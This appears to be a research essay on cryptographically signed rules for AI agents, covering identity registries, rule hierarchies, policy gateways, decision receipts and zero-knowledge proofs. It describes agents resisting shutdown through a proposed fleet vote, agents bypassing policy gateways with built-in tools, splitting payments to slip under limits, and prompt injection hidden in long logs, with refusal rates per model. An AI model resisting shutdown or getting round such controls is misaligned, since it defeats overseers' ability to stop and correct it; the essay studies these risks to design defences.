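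*AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported that the framework aims to cut costs and improve security so that more companies adopt agents. The framework is guidance for now, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, an analysis for European companies, reports that the standards agency plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Every agent operating in China might then need one.

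New rules from 11 Chinese government bodies encourage the use of a national digital identity system to verify AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*. But Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that China's five-year plan doesn't yet settle how an agent would prove its authority to act for a user.

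A registry of identities can still be used to control behaviour. If other agents and services deal only with registered agents, whoever runs the registry can make an operator adopt almost any rule by threatening suspension, even if no regulator signs a rule file.

Howlett's draft would give governments a direct role in the rules as well. It arranges authorities like folders on a computer:

```
federal government
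    New Jersey
        company
            billing department
                employee
                    agent
```

Each body can sign rules for everything below it. A lower body can tighten those rules but can't relax them. If New Jersey sets a payment limit of $5,000, the company can lower it to $1,000 but can't raise it to $10,000. Companies that join the scheme would refuse to deal with agents that lack a valid signed badge. An excluded agent could still run on its owner's machines, but it couldn't buy services or make payments through the network.

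Each country decides who holds its root key. Howlett asks, without answering, whether individual legislators should hold shares of that key and whether a court should sign as one body or as several judges. He describes the protocol as neutral about values and compatible with any legitimate government, but it would work equally well for an illegitimate government that held the key.

| Structure | Capture | Compelled signing | Conflicting countries |
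|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's local lists | No central target, but operators can pick lenient publishers | Operators abroad can decline the new rules | Each deployment can have its own list |
| AIGA's regional authorities | A few powerful bodies to influence | One region can't approve high-risk actions alone, but the root is exposed | Two regions must agree on high-risk approvals, with no procedure for a conflict of laws |
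| China's identity registry | Companies help write the standards | The state can act through registration providers | An agent working abroad may need several identities |
| Howlett's hierarchy | Whoever influences the top influences everything below | A government that controls the root needs no one else's consent | Separate hierarchies apply in an order that somebody must declare |

Local lists are the most sensible starting point, because no existing body has a good claim to hold a worldwide root key, and such a key would be hard to take back from whoever got control of it. A country can still require companies in its territory to include certain entries on their lists, and its courts can then hear complaints about that requirement.

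### Rules that conflict

Under Microsoft's merging rule, a prohibition in one bundle overrides the permissions in all the others. Any publisher with the right to issue prohibitions can therefore block the agent's work, so an operator should grant that right sparingly.

The method handles exceptions poorly. Suppose a government bans payments to a country and then licenses one charity to send medicine there. If the ban and the licence come in separate bundles, the ban takes precedence and the agent refuses the charity's payment. To allow the payment, the ban's publisher has to issue a new version that includes the exception, and every operator has to install it.

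Duties cause a deeper problem. Imagine that a company's payments agent receives these rules from two authorities:

```
tax authority:       report every payment above 10,000, with the payee's name
privacy authority:   never send a payee's name outside the company
```

When the agent pays an invoice for 15,000 dollars, it can't obey both the tax authority's rule, which requires it to send a report, and the rule that prohibits sending it. Under Microsoft's method, the prohibition takes precedence, so the company breaks the tax rule. Blocking the payment would avoid the conflict but leave the supplier unpaid. None of Microsoft's six categories of rules covers a duty to act, so the tax authority's rule could only appear as permission to send the report, which a prohibition always overrides.

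Howlett does allow duties. Within one hierarchy, the higher body's rule prevails, so a federal duty to report defeats a state's ban on reporting. This resolves the conflict, but real federal systems reserve some subjects for the states, which a simple order of folders can't express. For authorities in separate countries, the draft only permits several hierarchies with a declared order. A company that declares American rules first will break European rules whenever the two conflict, and European courts won't accept the declared order as a defence.

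| Conflict | Microsoft | Howlett |
|---|---|---|
| One body permits, another prohibits | The prohibition wins | A lower body may prohibit what a higher one permits, but not the reverse |
| One body requires, a body below it prohibits | The prohibition wins | The duty wins |
| Bodies in two countries require and prohibit | The prohibition wins | The hierarchy that comes first wins |

Software can detect such a conflict but shouldn't settle it. Before loading the combined rules, the verifier could test them on sample payments and warn the operator that a 15,000-dollar payment triggers both. A lawyer can then look for a way to satisfy both authorities, such as a report that identifies the payee by tax number. If there isn't one, a named person should choose which rule to follow and record the reason. Until the conflict is resolved, the agent should hold only the affected payments and process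 the rest.

### Valid orders that would cause harm

An order signed with a genuine key can still be terrible, either because somebody has stolen the key or because the people in charge have bad intentions. Aylward and Howlett disagree about whether AI systems should have any power to resist such an order.

Under AIGA, high-risk agents vote on orders and can block one, such as an order to shut down a hospital, if more than 75 percent of them reject it. In a fleet of 20 agents, at least 16 would have to reject the order.

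An argument for the vote is that it could stop an attack when every human safeguard has failed. A fleet-wide shutdown already needs signatures from several regions, so the vote matters only if an attacker has obtained them. The agents also switch to restricted mode while people investigate, which is close to what a careful operator would want for a hospital.

On the other hand, the vote could block a shutdown that people urgently need. Aylward relies on signed identities to stop an attacker from inventing extra voters, but signatures don't make the voters independent. Suppose each of the 20 agents has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good order. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that 16 or more reject it is about 3 in 10 trillion. If they all run the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is 10 percent. Someone who can mislead one agent with a false message about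 patients can then probably mislead all of them.

Much depends on what casts the votes, which the draft describes only as the agents' "internal policy". A fixed program that will not cut power while a patient is on a ventilator is a familiar kind of safety device, and engineers can test it in advance. An AI model that judges whether its own shutdown is justified is much harder to test.

Howlett does not recognise AI systems as governance authorities. Signing keys, rules and stop orders belong to a separate governance channel, and AI processes can see its results but can't act in it. Any authority can suspend an agent, end its session or halt it immediately, but only within the authority's own branch of the hierarchy. Every order goes into a log with its signature.

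This protects people from a faulty or manipulated agent, because the order doesn't depend on the agent's agreement. It also makes responsibility clear, since the log shows which key signed the order. But the agents below a key would also obey someone who had stolen it. Howlett requires several people to approve any use of a country's root key, but not of the keys that agencies and companies hold. A thief with one of those could halt a hospital's agents without an orderly shutdown, and they would stay down until the same or a higher authority signed an order to resume.

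The draft is also less strict in its details than its principle suggests. In one worked example, one program detects unusual transactions and another signs the stop order, possibly without any human involvement. A sample order in which an owner suspends his own agents is signed with the session key, the only key the AI process holds. This is probably an oversight, but software that copied the sample would let an agent sign orders in its owner's name.

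I think Howlett's principle is better for orders to stop, but agents can have more freedom to refuse orders to act. If the payments agent refuses to send a suspicious transfer, a person can still send it, whereas if it refuses to stop, it keeps running against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Anthropic's constitution allows refusals to act. Under the passage Abiri quotes, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

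A stop order can still cause harm, but better safeguards exist than a vote among agents. The operator can require several people to sign any order that affects a whole fleet, and can plan a gradual shutdown in which staff take over before the system stops.

An organisation needs to practise that plan, because it may find it can't do without the system. Abiri reports that the US military kept using Claude to process targets in Iran after a government-wide ban, because Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

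## Does a valid signature mean that the AI system follows the rules?

A valid signature on the payment rules shows that they haven't changed since somebody signed them with the finance office's key. Whether the agent stays within the 1,000-dollar limit depends on what happens after the signature check, and on whether the rules are code, a prompt or a training document. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to gather evidence about this later stage, but nearly all the test results come from the people who built the systems.

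### From the signed file to the payment

Suppose the agent tries to pay an invoice for 1,500 dollars. The signed limit will stop it only if four conditions hold.

The policy engine has to load the same bytes that the verifier checked, or an intruder could swap the file in between.

The engine also has to apply the rule as the finance director meant it. An invoice for 900 British pounds is worth more than 1,000 dollars, but an engine that compares only the numbers will let it through.

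Every payment has to pass through the engine. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent programs to an external policy gateway but left their built-in tools for files, web access and system commands switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway.

Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the engine. If it can write to the machine where the engine runs, it could change the engine's program or restart the engine without any rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent that can write code can in principle bypass any safeguard inside its own process.

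A signature helps only with the first condition. An operator can partly test the others by having the agent send $1,001 to one of the company's own accounts by every available route.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Even if all four conditions hold, the engine enforces only the rule as written. The agent could split the 1,500-dollar invoice into two payments of 750 dollars, neither of which would break the rule.

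Kaptein and colleagues argue that many violations arise from a sequence of actions that are each harmless on their own. For example, an agent that reads a customer database and then sends an email may be leaking data. Ordinary access control checks each action separately, so it can't detect this. They propose policies that calculate the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step, and the state of the organisation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

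The finance director could apply the idea by limiting the day's total for each supplier:

```
action:     initiate_payment
condition:  amount + paid_to_this_supplier_today > 1000
effect:     require_escalation
```

This stops the second payment of 750 dollars. However, the engine now needs a reliable record of earlier payments, and the signature on the rules doesn't cover that record. Anyone who can reset the day's total to zero can exceed the limit without changing the signed file.

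### An engine on a separate machine

Kodathala's aiAuthZ moves the policy engine to a gateway on a machine that the agent can't log in to. The gateway also holds the rules and the users' keys. Each message from a user carries a code that the user's software computes with a secret key. To use a tool, the agent must cite the latest verified message. The gateway looks up the sender's role, checks the details of the action, and allows or refuses it. An email that says "the owner has approved this" may mislead the agent, but it doesn't change the user's role.

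The gateway still can't control tools that don't go through it, so Kodathala offers three further protections. A scanning program warns the operator if the agent has other tools that do the same job. The operator can also put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest protection is to keep all passwords on the gateway, so that an agent that reaches the bank by another route can't log in.

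aiAuthZ protects its rules mainly by where it stores them. A company could combine it with signed bundles, so that an administrator of the gateway couldn't quietly change the limit either. The codes on users' messages are weaker evidence than Ed25519 signatures, because the gateway shares each user's secret key and could have produced the code itself.

Kodathala tested 15 AI models in eight attack scenarios based on a published study of agents in a live environment. No attack got past the gateway, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. As he acknowledges, a policy that forbids a tool can be expected to block it. The useful finding is that the result was the same for every model, even though they differed widely in how often they attempted the forbidden action.

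He also tested two models on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark by other researchers, using 20 combinations of task and attack. The attacks failed against both models even without the gateway, so it had little to improve. The gateway blocked seven actions that the attacker wanted, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent. If that one payment accounts for the whole drop, the figure probably rests on only five tasks.

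In a comparison, aiAuthZ blocked all nine cases, while one rival design blocked four and another blocked none. But Kodathala tested his own reconstructions of the rivals' policy logic, not their actual software. He describes the comparison as a test of which components matter. The scenarios and the benchmark come from outside sources, but he ran every test himself.

### Signed prompts

If the finance director writes the limit into the system prompt, no engine checks the model's decision before it reaches the bank. Kaptein and colleagues describe prompting as making violations less likely but unable to block one that the model attempts.

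Kodathala's tests give a rough idea of how unreliable a model's own judgement can be. He ran each scenario five times and counted a failure if the model tried the dangerous action even once, so the results are worst-case figures. Fourteen models completed all eight scenarios. Fable 5 refused every attack, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused only three. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four.

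In another test, he hid an instruction to send data to an outsider in the middle of a long, harmless log. He tried five models with logs of about 500 to 48,000 tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused with the shortest log but obeyed the instruction in all the longer ones. GPT-5 mini always refused, and two other models always obeyed. A payments agent that reads long email threads could face the same problem.

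A signature on the prompt doesn't change these odds, because the model receives the same words either way. The operator could add a sentence saying that the prompt passed a signature check, but an attacker can write that sentence too. A signed prompt is good enough for setting the tone of voice or giving opening hours, but the engine should enforce payment limits. The prompt can repeat those limits so that the agent doesn't waste time on payments that the engine will block.

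### Training documents and signed models

Even a perfect signature check on a training document provides no information about the running system, because the system doesn't load the document. Two other kinds of signature can provide some of that information.

A developer can sign the model itself. The signing tool hashes the files that contain the model's internal numbers, and the operator's verifier checks the hash before loading them. This detects a swapped or altered model. If an auditor tests a model and signs a report that includes the model's hash, an operator can also confirm that the report is about the model on its own servers. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can't hash the files, so they have to rely on the provider's word or on special hardware that reports what it has loaded.

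The developer can also sign a record of the training, called a training attestation. It might contain these hashes:

```
constitution:         version 3
generated examples:   made with version 3
training program:     release 2.1
starting model:       base model 7
finished model:       assistant model 7.4
```

This record links a version of the document to a particular model, which a signature on the document alone can't do. The generated examples need their own entry because the developer may train the model on them and never on the document. But the developer writes the record and could leave out other training data that taught the opposite. Secure hardware can make omissions harder by hashing the programs and data it loads and signing the hashes with a key inside the chip. An inspector then has to trust the chip's maker and check that no further training took place elsewhere.

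Even a complete and accurate record shows only what the model was trained on. A model may have trained on a thousand examples of asking for approval before a large payment and still not ask when an invoice is marked urgent. Somebody has to test the finished model to find that out, and the tests can estimate how often it fails but can't rule out failure.

### Signed receipts for each decision

Inspectors usually arrive after the agent has acted, so they need evidence of which rules were in force at the time. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes that the gateway sign a short record of each decision. For the 1,500-dollar invoice, a simplified receipt would look like this:

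```
tool_name:       initiate_payment
decision:        require_approval
policy_digest:   sha256:a8f3...
issued_at:       2026-10-05T09:30:00Z
issuer_id:       the gateway's key
signature:       Ed25519, over the fields above
```

The policy digest connects the receipt to the rules. The gateway computes it from a list of the rule files and their hashes, much as Microsoft does for a bundle's content hash, but adds the name of the engine. An inspector who has the finance office's signed bundle can repeat the calculation and check whether the digests match. Microsoft's hash for the same bundle would differ because Microsoft's manifest contains other fields, such as the publisher and version. The digest is optional in Farley's format, so a company that wants this link must require it.

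The gateway signs its own receipts, so a faulty gateway could apply last month's rules and record this month's digest. The inspector can't easily catch this from the receipt, because ordinary receipts leave out the details of the action, including the amount, for privacy. If a receipt includes a hash of those details, the inspector can ask the company for the payment order, check it against the hash and apply the rule to it. A separate type of receipt for spending does state the amount.

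Farley warns that a receipt recording "allow" doesn't show that the payment went through, and calls for a second receipt after the action to record the observed result.

Missing receipts are harder to notice. Each receipt can contain the hash of the one before it, like the entries in Mandato's log, so an operator can't delete one from the middle without detection. But if he deletes the last three of 50, the other 47 still verify. To guard against this, the gateway can regularly sign the number of receipts and the latest hash and send both to somebody outside the company. Farley leaves open who that should be. An operator could also show each inspector a different set of receipts, just as the operator of a transparency log could show different people different records.

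The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026, which expires in March 2027. Farley's company, ScopeBlind, makes the reference software. The draft lists 11 implementations, but eight come from ScopeBlind or its verification project. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon describe software that reads receipts or evaluates policies but doesn't issue receipts. The best independent evidence comes from Michael Msebenzi, who built his own verifier from the previous version of the draft. He found that its sections contradicted each other about which bytes the signature covers, and Farley corrected them. Msebenzi's work tested only the format, so it doesn't show whether any agent obeyed its rules.

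### Proofs that hide the payment

A company may need to convince an outsider that a payment obeyed the rules without revealing the payment. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Modern systems replace the questions with mathematics, producing one small proof file that anyone can check.

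The rule first has to become arithmetic. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates each condition into an expression that equals zero when the condition holds and is positive when it doesn't. "The payee is supplier 41" becomes (payee − 41)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such expressions is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication:

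```
rule:         payee is 41 or payee is 57
expression:   (payee - 41)^2 * (payee - 57)^2
payee 57:     256 * 0 = 0           obeys the rule
payee 60:     361 * 9 = 3249        breaks the rule
```

"Amount at most 1,000" needs a range check. A common method is to subtract the amount from 1,000 and write the result as a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, using each at most once:

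```
amount 800:     1000 - 800  =  200 = 128 + 64 + 8    proof possible
amount 1000:    1000 - 1000 =    0, an empty sum     proof possible
amount 1500:    1000 - 1500 = -500, no such sum      no proof
```

The prover keeps the amount and the chosen numbers secret and proves only that they satisfy the equations. A similar check has to show that the amount isn't negative.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a model that ties such a proof to a hash of the exact request. Otherwise, an agent could prove that some payment of 800 dollars is within the limit and then ask for a different payment. The model also ties the proof to the agent's identifier, the version of the rules, a hash of the circumstances, a time, and a number that the agent may use only once. The verifier sees all of these, but not the amount,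 the payee or the agent's secret key.

The hash of the request can still reveal the amount. If an inspector knows everything about a payment except a whole-dollar amount between 0 and 1,000, he can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which matches. Adding a long random number to the request before hashing prevents this. Farley does this in an optional mode that hides fields of a receipt.

Their prototype turns a small policy into 531 equations. On a desktop computer, creating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it about 309, averaged over 20 runs, and the proof was 805 bytes long. These times include starting the program, so a server that is already running would probably be faster. The prototype leaves out the hash of the circumstances and doesn't show the verifier the version of the rules. The paper appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Computer Science* in September 2026,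 but the measurements are the researchers' own, and they report that the equations have not been independently audited.

### What the verifier still has to trust

A valid proof for "amount at most 1,000" leaves several ways for the payment to go wrong.

The programmer may have turned the rule into the wrong equations. If he typed 10,000 as the limit by mistake, every proof will be valid for the wrong limit. An issuer can reduce this risk by having a second person check the equations, and by signing both the rules and the key that verifiers use to check the proofs. Gabbay's proposed certificate identifies this key and the program that translated the rules, so an inspector could compare both with the signed list.

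Somebody also has to generate the system's starting values honestly. Groth16, the method that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández chose, begins with secret random numbers that the participants must destroy. Anyone who kept them could make a valid-looking proof for a payment of 1,500 dollars. Other methods avoid this step but produce larger proofs.

Facts about the agent are another weak point. A rule may allow larger payments if the agent works for a senior manager. The agent supplies such facts secretly as part of the proof, and the published equations don't require anyone else to have confirmed them. The agent could therefore falsely claim to work for a senior manager unless the operator added a check, for example that the personnel department had signed the manager's rank.

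Lastly, the payment that reaches the bank may not be the one in the proof. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem, because the proof is finished before the payment starts. Circumstances can also change in between, for example if a government adds the payee to a sanctions list. They suggest using receipts or secure hardware to connect the two steps.

A zero-knowledge proof is more than the finance office needs for one comparison. Its gateway has to know the amount to send the payment, so it can check directly that the amount is no more than 1,000. A proof is worthwhile when the checker shouldn't see the data, such as when a company wants to show a customer that it followed its payment rules without revealing its prices.

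Gabbay shows how to certify a calculation in which each step refers to an earlier one, which could help when a check involves many steps. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover must also supply the steps for 2¹ and 2⁰, and a correct answer with a missing step fails. A daily total could be certified the same way, with each payment added to the previous total. Gabbay provides the mathematics and a plan for applying it to agents, but no speed measurements or tests on an agent.

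### Signed decisions by people

The payment rule sends large invoices to a person, so an inspector may also want proof of what that person decided. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) designed a record for a related case, in which monitoring software stops an agent whose behaviour has drifted and a person must decide whether it may continue.

The software first assembles the evidence: the time, the cause of the stop, a measure of the drift, a unique event number, and hashes of the approved starting state and the agent's recent actions. The person adds a name, a decision, a reason and a scope, then signs both parts with an Ed25519 key that the software doesn't have.

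Fernandez tested the design with a simulated model, which stopped 3,812 times. The software recovered by itself in 2,012 cases, and the other 1,800 ended with a signed decision. No people took part; a short program made the decisions by comparing the drift with fixed thresholds. Under the default settings, it let the agent continue all 1,800 times. With stricter settings, it refused 727 times and ordered a recalibration 36 times. The signatures verified equally well under both settings, so they don't show whether the decisions were sensible.

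In a second test the verifier detected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or replay a record. A third test required up to three signatures, and all 7,000 trials gave the expected result, including those where one person tried to sign twice. Ed25519 should produce these results if the software uses it correctly. A more informative test used repeated submissions of the same approval. The verifier accepted the approval 1,000 times within the permitted five minutes when it didn't store event numbers, but only once when it did. A payments system that doesn't store them could treat one approval as permission for many payments.

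All these tests are Fernandez's own, and they don't measure whether a signer has read the evidence. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too much information and too little time may approve everything. The signature then proves who clicked the button, which helps assign responsibility but does little to prevent the wrong payment.

### Does signing make bad rules look good?

A critic of signed rules could argue that the signature does harm by making bad rules seem more credible than they are. Suppose a company signs the rule "Take appropriate care with large payments", which is so vague that hardly any payment would clearly break it. The company's website shows a green tick beside "cryptographically verified". The tick is accurate, but a customer may conclude that somebody has checked whether the agent is safe.

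People who design these systems recognise the danger. Farley describes a signature that verifies only with a key from inside the receipt as "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it reassures people without proving anything. Gabbay notes that a certificate can't show that a policy was wisely chosen. Proofs and receipts could make the problem worse, since an impressive proof of compliance with a useless rule may persuade more people than the rule alone would.

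The argument for signing anyway is that a bad rule is better with a known author than without one. Fernandez makes this argument about human decisions. A person can sign a malicious order and the signature will verify, but that person can't easily deny signing it later. The same applies to mistakes. If the finance director signs a limit of 10,000 dollars instead of 1,000, the signature shows whose key approved it, and receipts with the rule set's digest show which payments the agent made under it. The office can then review those payments and issue a corrected rule set. With an unsigned file, the office might not even discover which server had the wrong limit.

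This reply is convincing for precise rules inside a company that keeps good records and wants to correct its mistakes. It is weaker when the people a rule harms can't see it or have no way to complain, because knowing who wrote the rule then doesn't lead to a correction. It also doesn't address the complaint about vague rules, since an inspector can't list the payments that broke a vague rule. None of these papers measured whether signatures make people trust rules too much, or whether signed rules get corrected sooner, so the size of either effect is unknown.

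Better labels would reduce the harm with little effort. Customers who read "Signed by the finance office on 1 October, unchanged since" know what the check established, whereas those who read "verified" have to guess. Similarly, Farley requires software that displays the evidence attached to receipts to visibly separate claims that an independent party has signed from those backed only by the gateway.

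An issuer can also sign a few test cases together with each rule:

```
pay 1000 dollars                      allow
pay 1001 dollars                      ask a person
pay 900 British pounds                ask a person
pay 750 dollars twice, same supplier  ask a person before the second
```

The operator runs these test cases through the engine before it goes live, which would catch the currency mistake and the split invoice. Someone has to decide what "take appropriate care" means before writing test cases for it, so asking for test cases before signing also exposes vague rules while they are still easy to change.
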